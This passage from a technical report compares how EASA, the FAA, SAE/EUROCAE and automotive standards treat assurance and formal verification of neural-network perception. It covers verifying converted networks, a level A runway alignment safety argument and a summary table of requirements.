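EASA allows more scope for formal methods than the car rules do, but asks for them in only a few places. It calls them a promising way to show compliance for robustness in difficult conditions, but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations, such as pixel-norm certificates. It also suggests using them to search for misleading inputs that developers can add to the training data.

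After training, engineers usually convert a network before installing it, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits so that it runs on a small aircraft computer. They then have to show that the properties they verified still hold. Running the same test data through both versions can help, but EASA expects specific methods, such as formal ones, to be necessary.

Proof suits this problem better than runway recognition because the original network provides the specification, and the proof only has to show that the converted network gives nearly the same answer. In the lane-keeping example, the measured error bound was 0.62 metres, and the vehicle proof holds for errors up to 0.7 metres. If engineers prove that conversion shifts the estimate by at most 5 centimetres, the installed network's bound is 0.67 metres and the vehicle proof still applies. The tools' limits on network size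 still apply, and any weakness in the original measurement carries over to the new bound.

Published experience with such methods comes mostly from easier tasks. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for ground maintenance. They checked its stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. EASA concluded that the tools still needed to scale better, particularly for networks with many inputs. Camera networks have far more inputs than the bearing network.

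### From guidance to rules

The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA began to turn it into rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the consultation ran for three months. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a second proposal will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. Systems will not be allowed to keep learning during operation, and the first version of the rules will limit how critical their functions can be.

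The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view in the same article and considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their decisions. Applied literally, this criterion would exclude most camera networks. EASA instead asks for an appropriate level of explanation, and for additional safety measures when developers can't fully explain a network.

EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the person responsible may be remote or absent, and to techniques such as reinforcement learning. A camera system that lands an aircraft without a pilot would count as advanced automation. The proposal does not approve any such system.

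The EU's AI Act is one reason for these rules. Its requirements for high-risk systems include data quality, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. They do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU must take them into account when it writes rules for each sector. EASA presents its 2025 proposal as a response to the Act's requirements. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The postponement does not relax existing vehicle and aircraft safety law.

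### The joint aviation standard

EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traditionally accept the same industry standards, so manufacturers don't have to prove the same thing twice. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a draft, limits the first edition to networks that stop learning before installation and to functions up to level C. The approach is performance-based, in which safety means meeting thresholds and accepting a defined amount of error.

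The draft drew about 1,800 comments in its first ballot. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 now lists the date as 31 December 2026 and the standard as still a draft. It would not cover a network whose failure could crash an airliner.

Both authorities have reservations. EASA wants the standard to be ready in time for its own rules and to draw on a wide range of industry experience. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished network. It wants applicants to set requirements for the network's accuracy, expected error, confidence level and sensitivity to input changes, for how completely the data cover the valid inputs, and for how the network behaves outside its ODD.

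That list asks for both kinds of guarantee. Expected error and confidence are statistical quantities that a test on independent data can estimate, while a formal tool can sometimes prove a limit on sensitivity. For the pedestrian detector, a developer might report a miss rate with its confidence bound, then prove that a small amount of sensor noise doesn't make the detector miss a pedestrian it had detected. The developer would need both results because they meet different requirements.

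### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has not written detailed rules for machine learning. Its 2024 roadmap acknowledges that existing software guidance is inadequate for learned systems and proposes gaining experience with less critical functions first. The FAA and each applicant agree on the necessary evidence in a document called an issue paper.

Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such agreement, for a small Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins supplied the network's design, its ODD, details of its training data and test results. The case shows that the FAA can accept a neural network under existing procedures. It is a weak precedent for a network that guides a landing from camera images, because the Collins network's inputs are numbers and a bad recommendation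 has minor consequences.

In the roadmap, the FAA treats formal methods mainly as a research topic. It wants to know how well formal and numerical methods can analyse a network during training and approval, and how the results relate to the safety of the whole aircraft. It also plans research on runtime assurance and asks why a backup that can guarantee safe behaviour should not be the main system. One answer is that the backup in a Simplex design usually can't do the whole job. In 2024 the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

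Until then, the FAA is exploring arguments based on three "overarching properties". Intent means the requirements describe what people want. Correctness means the system meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means any behaviour beyond the requirements does no unacceptable harm.

In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) try this approach on a hypothetical level A system. After touchdown, neural networks use images from three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway centreline. The FAA sponsored the work, but it is not FAA policy.

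Innocuity is the hardest property to establish, because engineers can't divide a network into parts and match each part to a requirement. Paul and colleagues list every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome and require a way to prevent each one. They accept that the network may give a wrong answer for an ordinary image it has never seen, and that requirements on the network alone can't control this. So they require the flight management system to announce a failure when the three estimates all disagree for ten cycles in a row.

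A common-cause failure would defeat this safeguard. If low sun on a wet runway shifts all three estimates 2 metres to the left, they still agree and the system gives no warning. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to prove that a list of failures is complete. Their argument is a useful template, but a real level A system would still have to supply the evidence for it.

### Requirements compared

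General AI standards also cover formal proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, and a draft ISO/IEC standard on testing AI systems includes theorem proving and model checking. Developers can cite the methods in these documents as recognised ones, but a vehicle or aviation authority still decides whether the proved property matters for safety.

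| Body or document | Main evidence for perception | Numerical target | Place of formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Analysis and tests of hardware and software faults | Under 10⁻⁸ random hardware failures per hour at level D; none for network errors | Recommended for software units at levels C and D |
| ISO 21448 | Hazard analysis, tests of known and unknown scenarios, monitoring in service | Developer derives one | Not required |
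| ISO/PAS 8800 | Requirements, data records, tests and an assurance argument | None | Not required |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Tests and a safety argument for the whole driving system | None; a draft suggested similar road testing for levels 2 and 3 | Not required |
| UL 4600 | Independently assessed safety case, with measurements after release | Developer sets one | Allowed |
| AMLAS | Argument and evidence for each of six stages | Comes from the vehicle's safety requirements | Allowed, alongside tests |
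| EU, Regulation 2022/1426 | Documentation, audits, tests, reports from service | Indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | Not required |
| UN, draft on automated driving | Safety case, audit, tests, monitoring | None | Not required |
| UK, 2024 Act | Authorisation against safety principles | None; careful and competent human driver | Not required |
| US, NHTSA | Manufacturer's own certification, then crash reports and recalls | None for missed pedestrians | Not required |
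| China | Approval of individual models for limited conditions | None for missed pedestrians | Not required |
| EASA | Learning assurance: data, tests, stability, robustness, monitoring | Comes from the aircraft's safety assessment | Promising for robustness; expected when checking a converted network |
| SAE and EUROCAE, draft | Controlled development and performance thresholds, up to level C | Comes from the system's requirements | No general requirement for a proof |
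| FAA | Evidence agreed for each project | Comes from the aircraft's safety assessment | Research topic |
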